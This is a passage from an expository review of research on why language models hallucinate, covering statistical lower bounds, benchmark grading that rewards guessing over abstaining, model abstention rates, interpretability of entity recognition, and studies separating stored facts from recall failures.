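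For birthdays there are 364 wrong answers. With a singleton rate of 0.20, 100 million examples and $\delta=0$, the bound is

$$0.20-0.0055-0.0146\approx0.18$$

So at least 18% of the model's responses to questions about birthdays would be false. Kalai and colleagues simplify this by saying that a singleton rate of 20% means at least 20% hallucinations, which leaves out the correction terms. Those terms make little difference here, but with only a million examples they would lower the bound to about 8%. The bound is also close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that, with these numbers, would very probably err no more than about 20% of the time.

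### Writing and judging

The 2025 paper derives limits of this kind from a comparison between writing a true statement and recognising one. Kalai and colleagues use the model as a judge, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible false statements. They test this judge on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. If it misclassifies a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of them (the letters stand for "is it valid"), then

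$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid responses.

Suppose a model has never seen a particular person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one, and is wrong on half of the test. There are two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know", and $\delta$ is zero because no response exceeds the cut-off. The error rate must then be at least $2\times\tfrac12-\tfrac{2}{364}\approx0.995$. The actual rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

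This inequality also covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, even though the question contained the word. The model processes text as tokens rather than letters, so it counts letters poorly. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 got the answer right by spelling the word out. A statistical theory of error is therefore broader than a theory of missing knowledge, and only the singleton bound directly supports the missing-knowledge theory.

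### What the assumptions exclude

The assumption that all candidate answers are equally likely is reasonable for birthdays but not for birthplaces, which a surname can help to predict. Such a pattern can push the error rate below the singleton bound. Because the theorem treats all wrong answers alike, it predicts how many errors a model will make but not which ones. The strongest argument for missing knowledge therefore applies to exactly those facts for which the model has no schema to follow.

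Kalai and Vempala's original version has a similar condition, called regularity, which requires that unseen statements be, on average, equally likely to be true. They also consider a weaker form, which *Innovation* (2026) describes as letting that probability differ from the average by up to a fixed factor. *Innovation* also points out that one form of the original bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption to remove this dependence on corpus size.

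Invented references are among the best-known fabrications, but they are harder to explain this way. Authors and publishers want people to notice their work, so an article's title tends to appear on several web pages and in other articles' bibliographies. Few titles should therefore be singletons, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that it isn't statistically necessary for models to invent them. They suggest that models may have too little capacity to store all the titles. That would still be a knowledge gap, but one we can't predict by counting how often facts appear in training.

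*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that an experimental study by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the relationship the theory posits between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

### A gap does not force an answer

A model could give the correct date for everyone whose birthday it has seen and reply "I don't know" about everyone else. It would make no errors, which seems to contradict the bound of 18%.

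A model that always replies "I don't know" can avoid fabricating because it is miscalibrated. In the example above, about 20% of the source's birthday statements give a date for someone outside the training data. The model replies "I don't know" for all of these people, so it departs from the source in about 20% of cases. This makes $\delta$ about 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate and leaves a bound of zero. The theorem therefore requires a model to fabricate only if it also imitates how often people state such facts. Obituary writers usually know the date, so a model trained to predict obituaries learns to supply one.

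Later training can break this imitation. OpenAI's measurements on a multiple-choice test, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good responses. Kalai and Vempala take this as an example of their theory's prediction that when developers reduce hallucinations, calibration gets worse. Fine-tuning can also increase hallucinations if its examples contain facts the model has not learned. So missing knowledge explains why a model fabricates straight after pre-training, but explaining why a finished chatbot still does requires a reason why later training hasn't taught it to abstain more often.

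### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering never lowers the expected score, however small $p$ is.

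Now suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points. The expected score for answering becomes

$$p-(1-p)L$$

which is better than zero only if $p>L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct. With a penalty of three the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of nine it is 90%.

| Chance that the answer is correct | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
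|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a stranger's birthday) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing twenty strangers' birthdays earns about a twentieth of a point on average. A guess at a birthplace from a surname could easily be right 30% of the time, so twenty of those guesses would earn six points. Right-or-wrong grading therefore rewards guessing most where a schema supplies a plausible answer. A penalty doesn't always remove this reward. If a pattern is right 95% of the time, the best policy is to follow it even when a wrong answer loses nine points, whether or not the model has any record of the person.

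Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale, and its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. They don't think adding more tests for hallucination will help much, because developers focus mostly on the main tests. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question of the existing tests, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain.

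The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the causal claim is less certain. Developers choose training data and methods partly by test scores, and it would be surprising if this had no effect. However, Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading schemes and compare them, so they have shown that the incentive exists but not how much fabrication it causes.

### How often models err and abstain

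A model can score higher on accuracy than another model and still give far more wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the remaining 63.2%.

Then the researchers told GPT-5-mini that wrong answers carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess. It declined only 1.5% of the questions, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. It gave about 62 more answers per hundred questions than it had without that instruction, and about six of them were correct. More than 40% of its original answers had been correct, compared with roughly one in ten of the extra guesses, so it had mostly abstained on questions it could not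 answer.

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran the same questions on four of the leading models of the time. They also tried a simple check, in which a model answers twice, compares its two answers, and declines if they are inconsistent. They report each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of one point per error, and the difference between these gives the error rate. (The figures are percentages of all questions and may be off by a point because of rounding.)

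| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy by 12 points, but it moves up to second place with a penalty of one point per error because it declined to answer a third of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro almost never declined, but it comes first under both scoring methods because it answered more questions correctly.

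The check removed about two thirds of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. In those cases the model judged its own answers inconsistent with each other, as one would expect if it lacked the fact and was picking more or less at random. The other third passed the check, so the model presumably made much the same mistake twice. The check removed only a third of Claude's errors, perhaps because Claude had already declined many of the questions on which its answers would have varied. Blind guessing doesn't explain the repeated errors, which could come from a strong pattern or from something false that the model has stored.

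Models can adjust their caution when told the stakes, but not enough. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, all four models scored higher when the question stated the scoring rule. Grok 4 improved most, from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question. But when the stated penalty was three or nine points, all four had negative scores and would have done better by never answering.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions that the models should mostly be unable to answer. Some were about invented people or things, some about events after the model's training ended, and some about very obscure facts. Others asked for a value that the researchers had left out of a document they supplied. The researchers sorted replies into abstentions, hedged answers, correct unqualified answers, and wrong unqualified answers. They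 scored each model from 0 to 1 on a combination of its restraint, its avoidance of unqualified falsehoods, and the accuracy of its stated confidence. The scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81.

These scores are not error rates, and they come from models answering without search or extended reasoning. But they vary widely, and differences in reading ability don't explain the variation, because the same models were almost perfect at finding information that a document did contain. Şenol and colleagues also found that models that held back from answering more often were not reliably better at judging their own confidence.

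### Signals for familiar names

If a model chooses which questions to decline better than chance, something inside it must distinguish those questions from the rest. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found part of this mechanism in Gemma 2, a family of models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an item known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

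They then examined the model's internal activity at the last token of each name using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks the activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others almost exclusively on unknown ones, and the best of them worked for all four types of item. One "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of the basketball player's name, and on "Turquoise Submarine", a nonexistent Beatles song.

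Ferrando and colleagues changed these features to test whether they affect the answer. They asked the smaller chat model 100 questions about unknown items, some of which it would normally decline to answer. It declined almost all of them when they strengthened the "unknown" feature, and far fewer when they altered its weights so that it could no longer represent that feature. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model fabricate an answer about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, which it normally declined to do.

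The "unknown" feature triggers a refusal, and it also seems able to block the model from retrieving facts it has stored. Some parts of the model, called attention heads, copy facts about a name to the point where the answer begins. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was famous.

These results warrant caution. The changes were roughly twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels are imperfect, because a model may get every question about a film wrong and still have stored something about it.

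The features were already present in the base model, before it was fine-tuned to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing signal. If so, a pre-trained model that invents a birthday may already contain a signal that the name is unfamiliar, but its training has not connected that signal to the answer "I don't know".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The model declines by default because its "can't answer" features are active unless other features, which respond to familiar names, suppress them. When asked which sport a person plays, it answers basketball for Michael Jordan and declines to answer for Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, it answered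 that Batkin plays chess.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for, and that recognition can lead it to fabricate an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper that other people wrote. They attribute this to the model recognising Karpathy's name, which suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall one of his papers. Similarly, a model that had seen Ferrante's name on several lists of bridges, but never his birthplace, might be more likely to fabricate a birthplace than a model that had never seen his name.

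Models do have other warning signs. In another Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature, active just before the answer, that distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with a score of 73, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The feature responds to the whole question rather than to the name alone, as the Karpathy case requires. It is useful, but it would still miss many errors.

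### Are these errors unavoidable?

Several researchers have argued that no language model can be free of hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) summarises one proof by Xu and colleagues, who define hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a computable source of truth. No model can learn every computable function, so every model must disagree with at least one of these sources. Karpowicz's own theorem treats a model's components as bidders in an auction, each with part of the relevant knowledge. When they compete over a fact they have in common, no way of combining them can at once be truthful, avoid adding unearned confidence, use all the relevant components and give the best possible answer.

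Karpowicz says the theorem does not mean that every model or every query must fail. It also covers excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer. In one of his examples, a user asks for the outcome of negotiations, but the model has only the fact that they took place. It can answer that they took place and that it lacks the outcome. Karpowicz counts this answer as a sacrifice because the user may find it unsatisfying, but it is not a fabrication.

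More abstract work studies programs that see examples from a formal language (a set of valid strings) and have to generate more. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for any positive error rate, there are collections of languages that no algorithm can generate at a lower error rate, however small a part of the language it tries to cover. The result is about those collections, and it doesn't show that a chatbot has to invent a date when someone asks for a birthday.

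Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This chatbot would be very limited but would never hallucinate. Karpowicz cites Suzuki and colleagues, who show that hallucinations can become statistically negligible if the training data are good and plentiful enough.

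The claim that fabrication is inevitable seems to conflate lacking a fact with answering anyway. Every model will lack some facts. Whether it fabricates them depends on how well it can detect the gap and on how many correct answers its developers are willing to lose. For every hundred SimpleQA questions, the consistency check removed 19 of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers and ten of its correct ones. It could not catch the nine errors where the model's answers were consistent.

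## How many errors concern facts the model has already stored?

The statistical case for missing knowledge rests on facts that appear once or never in the training text. But models also make mistakes about famous bands and buildings, which many web pages describe. Calderon and colleagues tried to count how many errors concern facts that a model has stored but can't produce. Most errors were of this kind in the best models they tested, which were among the leading models at the start of 2026. That result depends on how they decided whether a model had stored a fact, because nobody can simply look up a fact in a model's weights.

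### One fact, ten questions

Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. It covers 2,150 facts, each connecting two things in the order the article mentions them. One example is that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. The test includes ten questions about each fact.

Two of the questions test *encoding*, or whether the fact is in the weights. In one, the model gets the article up to the point where "the Boardwalk" would appear, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. In the other, it gets the same passage and has to answer a question about where the band first played. The passage resembles the model's training text, so it should elicit the fact if any prompt can.

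Four questions test *recall*, without the passage. Two are different wordings of a direct question, which follows the article's order ("Where did Oasis play their first show?"). The other two are different wordings of a question that reverses it ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these, so the model only has to pick, for example, Oasis from a list of four bands.

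Each model answered every question eight times without *thinking* and eight times with it. (Thinking means writing out intermediate text before the answer.) This produced about 4.5 million responses, which another model graded. The grade for a question $q$ is

$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct responses and $i_q$ the number that contradict the fact. Replies such as "I don't know" count neither way. If a model answers "the Boardwalk" five times, names another club twice and declines once, its grade is 5/7, or about 0.71.

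A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions without thinking, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues combine these results into five profiles.

| Profile | Encodes the fact | Knows it without thinking | Knows it with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
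| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

A model with a "lost key", which can name the club but not the band, has a recall failure if thinking doesn't help.

### Most errors were recall failures

The next table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for seven of the 13 models. Gemma 3 is a family of Google models, and the number after each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

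| | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
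| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. If we count as errors the facts that a model doesn't know even with thinking, recall failures make up 72% of GPT-5.2's errors, 75% of GPT-5's and 87% of Gemini 3 Pro's.

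Among the Gemma models, encoding failures drop from 85% to 23% as size increases, while recall failures rise from 13% to about 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model bigger adds to what it stores but does not necessarily improve its access. The table suggests that access did improve with size, and that recall failures became more common because the larger models had many more stored facts that they could fail to recall. Gemma 3 1B directly recalled only 6% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 24% for the 4B model, 37% for the 12B model and 47% for the 27B model.

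The rarity of a fact affected recall more than storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least and most viewed fifths of the Wikipedia articles. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least viewed articles and 99.5% of those from the most viewed, a gap of five points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% and 84.6% respectively, a gap of 21 points.

Most models also did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74%. Researchers had already found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when given B, and called this the *reversal curse*. In the multiple-choice versions, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble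 recalling it in reverse.

That inference seems too strong. If "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from each band and check where it first played, which is the direct order. It can therefore answer the multiple-choice question correctly without any stored link from the club to the band. A correct answer still confirms that the model has stored something about the gig, which is enough for counting recall failures.

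### How thinking helps

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered far fewer of the facts they had not encoded (the paper gives both 5–15% and 5–20%). Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest, adding 20 points to Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts and 11 points to its recall of popular ones.

With thinking, these models became more consistent and more often gave the correct answer nearly every time. This is evidence against the explanation that thinking makes answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be correct by luck. That explanation better fits the Gemma models, which had no such training and were only instructed to reason step by step. They became more likely to answer correctly at least once but less likely to do so reliably.

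Thinking might also let a model work out the answer from other facts, but there is little to work out in a simple question such as where Oasis first played. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the repeated sentence. On a set of simpler questions, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

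Repeating the sentence worked better than writing it once, so the model apparently uses the extra tokens for additional computation, regardless of their content. On SimpleQA, however, results got worse when the filler grew beyond about 2,000 tokens. Ordinary thinking scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets, which suggests that meaningless text provides most of the benefit of thinking when a model answers only once.

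The content of the thinking matters too. When the researchers asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, the model answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then deleted the statement containing the answer, turned thinking off, and gave the model the rest of the list. It answered correctly again, but failed when they replaced the list with filler of the same length. The list makes the question easier because the model only has to name the king after the ninth.

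Gekhman and colleagues call this effect *factual priming* and compare it to the spread of activation between related ideas in human memory. In activation-monitoring theory, the same process brings "sleep" to mind after a list of related words. Recalling related material can therefore lead to either a true or a false answer.

A language model may also fabricate the related facts. The researchers used a model with web search to check the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced while thinking. On the simpler questions, 71.1% of its final answers were correct when all those facts were true, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA, the figures were 41.4% and 26.4%. Much of this difference probably arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. The difference was smaller but still present when the researchers compared different attempts at the same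 question. Even that comparison can't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

Some of the facts that models still fail to recall with thinking may also be recoverable. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to reason do not, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, but that further training can improve this. Failing to recall a fact in WikiProfile under one way of thinking therefore does not prove that the model can never recall it.

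### Looking for the answer inside the model

If a model has stored a fact that it almost never states, its internal activity might still reveal it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this on three models with seven to nine billion weights. They used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it wasn't among them.

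They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is correct. To measure how well the model knows a fact, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculated

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The score can come from the probe or from the model's output probabilities. A model has *hidden knowledge* if $K$ is higher, on average, with the probe than with any score based on the outputs.

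One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Pairing each of the two acceptable answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, so $K$ was 0.375, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

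Across the three models, $K$ was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on the outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so it varies a lot between models of similar size. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when the definition also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

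A probe can succeed for reasons other than a stored fact. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that ten visible features of an answer's text could predict whether it was correct at least as well as a probe could. The paper also tested a very small model on 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and the model answered "YES" every time. A probe distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the difference between the model's own probabilities for "YES" and "NO" scored 0.89. Most of the knowledge that seemed hidden was therefore visible in the output probabilities, though these favoured "YES" so heavily that the model never answered "NO".

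*Inside-Out* largely avoids the second problem because it compares the probe with several scores based on the model's outputs, including the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. The study may be more vulnerable to the first problem, since a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers can also learn how each kind tends to look. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) raises a related worry, that the internal signals of truth weaken when researchers make superficial changes to a statement. Probes therefore support the idea that models store facts they don't state, but they don't show how common this was in the much larger models that Calderon and colleagues tested.

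### Testing the count

The claim that most errors are recall failures depends heavily on the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two questions, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four recall questions. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, but all four recall questions for only 65%. So with thinking turned off, about half of its recall failures concern facts that it gave correctly when the question followed the article's order.

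With thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for about 95% of the facts it had encoded. If we ignored the reverse questions, recall failures would make up only about 5% of all facts, roughly the same share as the facts GPT-5 had not encoded. As a rough estimate from rounded figures, their share of its errors would fall from 75% to around half. Counting the reverse questions is reasonable, since someone who asks which band first played at the Boardwalk deserves a correct answer too. But if recall failures account for most errors only when reverse questions are included, we shouldn't expect the same proportion among the questions people usually ask.

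Other choices mattered less. The main findings survived when Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, and the two wordings of each question made no significant difference. Strict grading is also unlikely to explain many of the failures, because the grader judged whether each answer agreed with the fact instead of requiring an exact match. A second grader, based on a different model, agreed with the first on 98% of the responses they compared. Strict grading can be a serious problem in other studies. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 questions that a model seemed to get wrong only after fine-tuning, and attributes 77% of these errors to answers with the wrong format or length.

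The passage in the encoding questions is a bigger concern, because it might let a model guess the answer. Suppose the passage mentions that Ferrante's parents ran a bakery in Cleveland, and stops just before giving his birthplace, which is also Cleveland. A model with no record of his birthplace could reasonably fill in "Cleveland" by schema-driven reconstruction, and would then count as having encoded the fact.

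Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. In one of their examples, the passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money and stops before the name of its bassist, Bobby Paterson. It is hard to see how a model could guess that name. The results for thinking also count against widespread guessing. The model doesn't have the passage when it thinks about a recall question, so if "encoded" facts were mostly lucky guesses, thinking shouldn't recover so many more of them than of the other facts. (This isn't conclusive, because predictable facts may be easier both to guess and to recover.)

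The encoding test may count some guesses as stored facts. The smallest Gemma model passed it for 14% of the facts but directly recalled only 1% of all facts. It may have guessed from the passage, or it may have stored the facts and recalled them badly. That 14% is more than all the recall failures of Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5, which make up only 11 or 12% of the facts. The facts need not be the same ones, and the larger models probably recall most of the guessable facts, but guesses could still account for a noticeable part of their recall failures. Running the completion task on invented facts, or on events from after the model's training, would show how large a part.

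Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied the same problem with a much smaller hint. They gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue, much as hearing the first sound of a word often helps people produce it when they can't quite think of it. Among answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model.

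But a correct first token can also help a model guess. If you know that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P", you can guess Paris without knowing the fact. To test this, the researchers also gave four of the models an incorrect first token that fit the same type of answer and that the model rated about as likely as the correct one, such as "L" for London. They used questions where the correct first token was not among the model's own likely candidates. If the token only narrowed the options, a model should be as confident after "L" as after "P".

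The models were more confident after the correct token on 60 to 67% of the questions, where chance would be 50%, so they had some information about the correct answer beyond the hint. But they were no more confident on the other 33 to 40%, so a corrected error does not prove that the model had stored the fact. Sok and colleagues also found that one model rarely started the answer correctly by itself, because it was usually even more confident in its own wrong start.

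If models have stored facts that they can't recall, training them to recall other facts might help. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to reward three models for correct answers, and tested them only on facts not used in this training. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

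Before this training, the researchers had drawn 128 answers to each question. Among questions the models initially got wrong, training fixed about 84% of those with at least 65 correct answers out of 128, about 52% of those with nine to 16, and 6 to 13% of those with none. This pattern fits the idea that some stored facts are harder for models to retrieve than others. But the training could also have taught the models to guess better, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations. The training brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, which is much harder, and Llama's accuracy fell from 5.4% to 4.7%. The models may not have stored many of the facts that SimpleQA tests.

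WikiProfile's facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers very likely include in their training data. Even its "rare" facts concern subjects with their own article. A model can encode 98% of such facts and still lack most people's birthdays, so the result is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's argument about facts that appear once or never. It does contradict the strong missing-knowledge view, that models fabricate only when they lack the fact, unless nearly all the apparent recall failures involve facts the model guessed from the passage and had never stored.

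The profiles don't show whether schemas caused these errors, because they record that a model's answers contradicted a fact but not what the answers were. When Gemma 2 9B attributed the Volvo bus to BMW, the likely source was a specific fact about an engine with the same name, rather than a general idea of who makes buses. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking gave 2019 as the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame admitted Mary Engle Pennington. The correct year was 2018, and no obvious schema favours 2019. To show that a schema supplied a wrong answer, researchers have to compare the answer with what is typical for facts of that kind.

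## Can errors from missing knowledge be told apart from errors made despite knowledge?

Calderon and colleagues needed a Wikipedia passage to test whether a model had stored a fact. A simpler approach is to ask the question again in different words and see whether the answer changes from "Naples" to "Cleveland". Kim and colleagues used this idea to classify errors, in what they call a re-elicitation test.

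### The re-elicitation test

For each question, the researchers prepare a set of test conditions. A condition combines a paraphrase that adds no hints, an instruction about the form of the answer, and a setting for how the program picks tokens. If the model gets the original question wrong, the error receives one of three labels:

- It is a *semantic illusion* if the model answers correctly under at least one condition.
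- It is a *confabulation* if the model never answers correctly and never expresses doubt.
- It is *expressed uncertainty* if the model never answers correctly but says under at least one condition that it doesn't know or isn't sure.

Kim and colleagues count illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty. They expect that easy changes to the prompt will fix illusions, but that fixing confabulations will take outside information or further training.

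The term "semantic illusion" comes from a 1981 psychology paper by Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson. If you ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. Kim and colleagues borrow the idea that someone can have the relevant knowledge and still give a wrong answer. The parallel is loose, because people fail to notice a false premise in the Moses question, and a plain question about a birthplace has no false premise.

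Under these labels, one correct answer is also enough to make an error an illusion, however often the model says "I don't know" under other conditions. As the definition stands, this is true even if the model answered the original question with "I don't know", which conflicts with Kim and colleagues' own view that a hallucination is a confident error.

Still, a test that takes little effort would be useful. Of the 91 papers on hallucination that Kim and colleagues reviewed, 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of these had never checked whether rephrasing the prompt made the errors disappear.

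### Illusions outnumbered confabulations

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They wrote up to 30 paraphrases of each question and combined them with five settings for picking tokens and three instructions that asked for the answer alone. In a second version of the test, they added a fourth instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table shows how the errors divided with ten paraphrases per question.

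| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only instructions | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With "I don't know" invited | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Most confabulations lost that label once one instruction allowed the model to admit ignorance. The answer-only instructions had discouraged this, much as tests that give no credit for "I don't know" do. But a single expression of doubt is enough to change the label, so the result doesn't show that the models usually admitted ignorance when they could. In the remaining 4%, the model gave false answers under every wording, even when it was allowed to admit ignorance.

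Illusions stayed at about the same level, but this is less informative than it looks because, under the definitions, an extra instruction can add illusions but can't remove any. The 62% also doesn't estimate how often illusions occur in ordinary use, because Kim and colleagues built their question set to cover all the categories.

### What one correct answer is worth

Testing more paraphrases can change an error's label from confabulation to illusion, but never the reverse, because a correct answer to an earlier paraphrase still counts. The labels might therefore depend on how many paraphrases the researchers tried. Kim and colleagues found that labels based on ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30, with a kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They describe the confabulation rate as an upper bound on the knowledge that prompts can't reach.

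This bound holds only if a correct answer always counts as access to knowledge. A model could also guess correctly, and the test gives it many chances. If each guess has probability $p$ of being correct and the model makes $n$ independent guesses, the chance that at least one is correct is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance that one guess is correct | 10 guesses | 30 guesses | 150 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
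| 1 in 365 (a stranger's birthday) | 3% | 8% | 34% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 78% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | nearly 100% |

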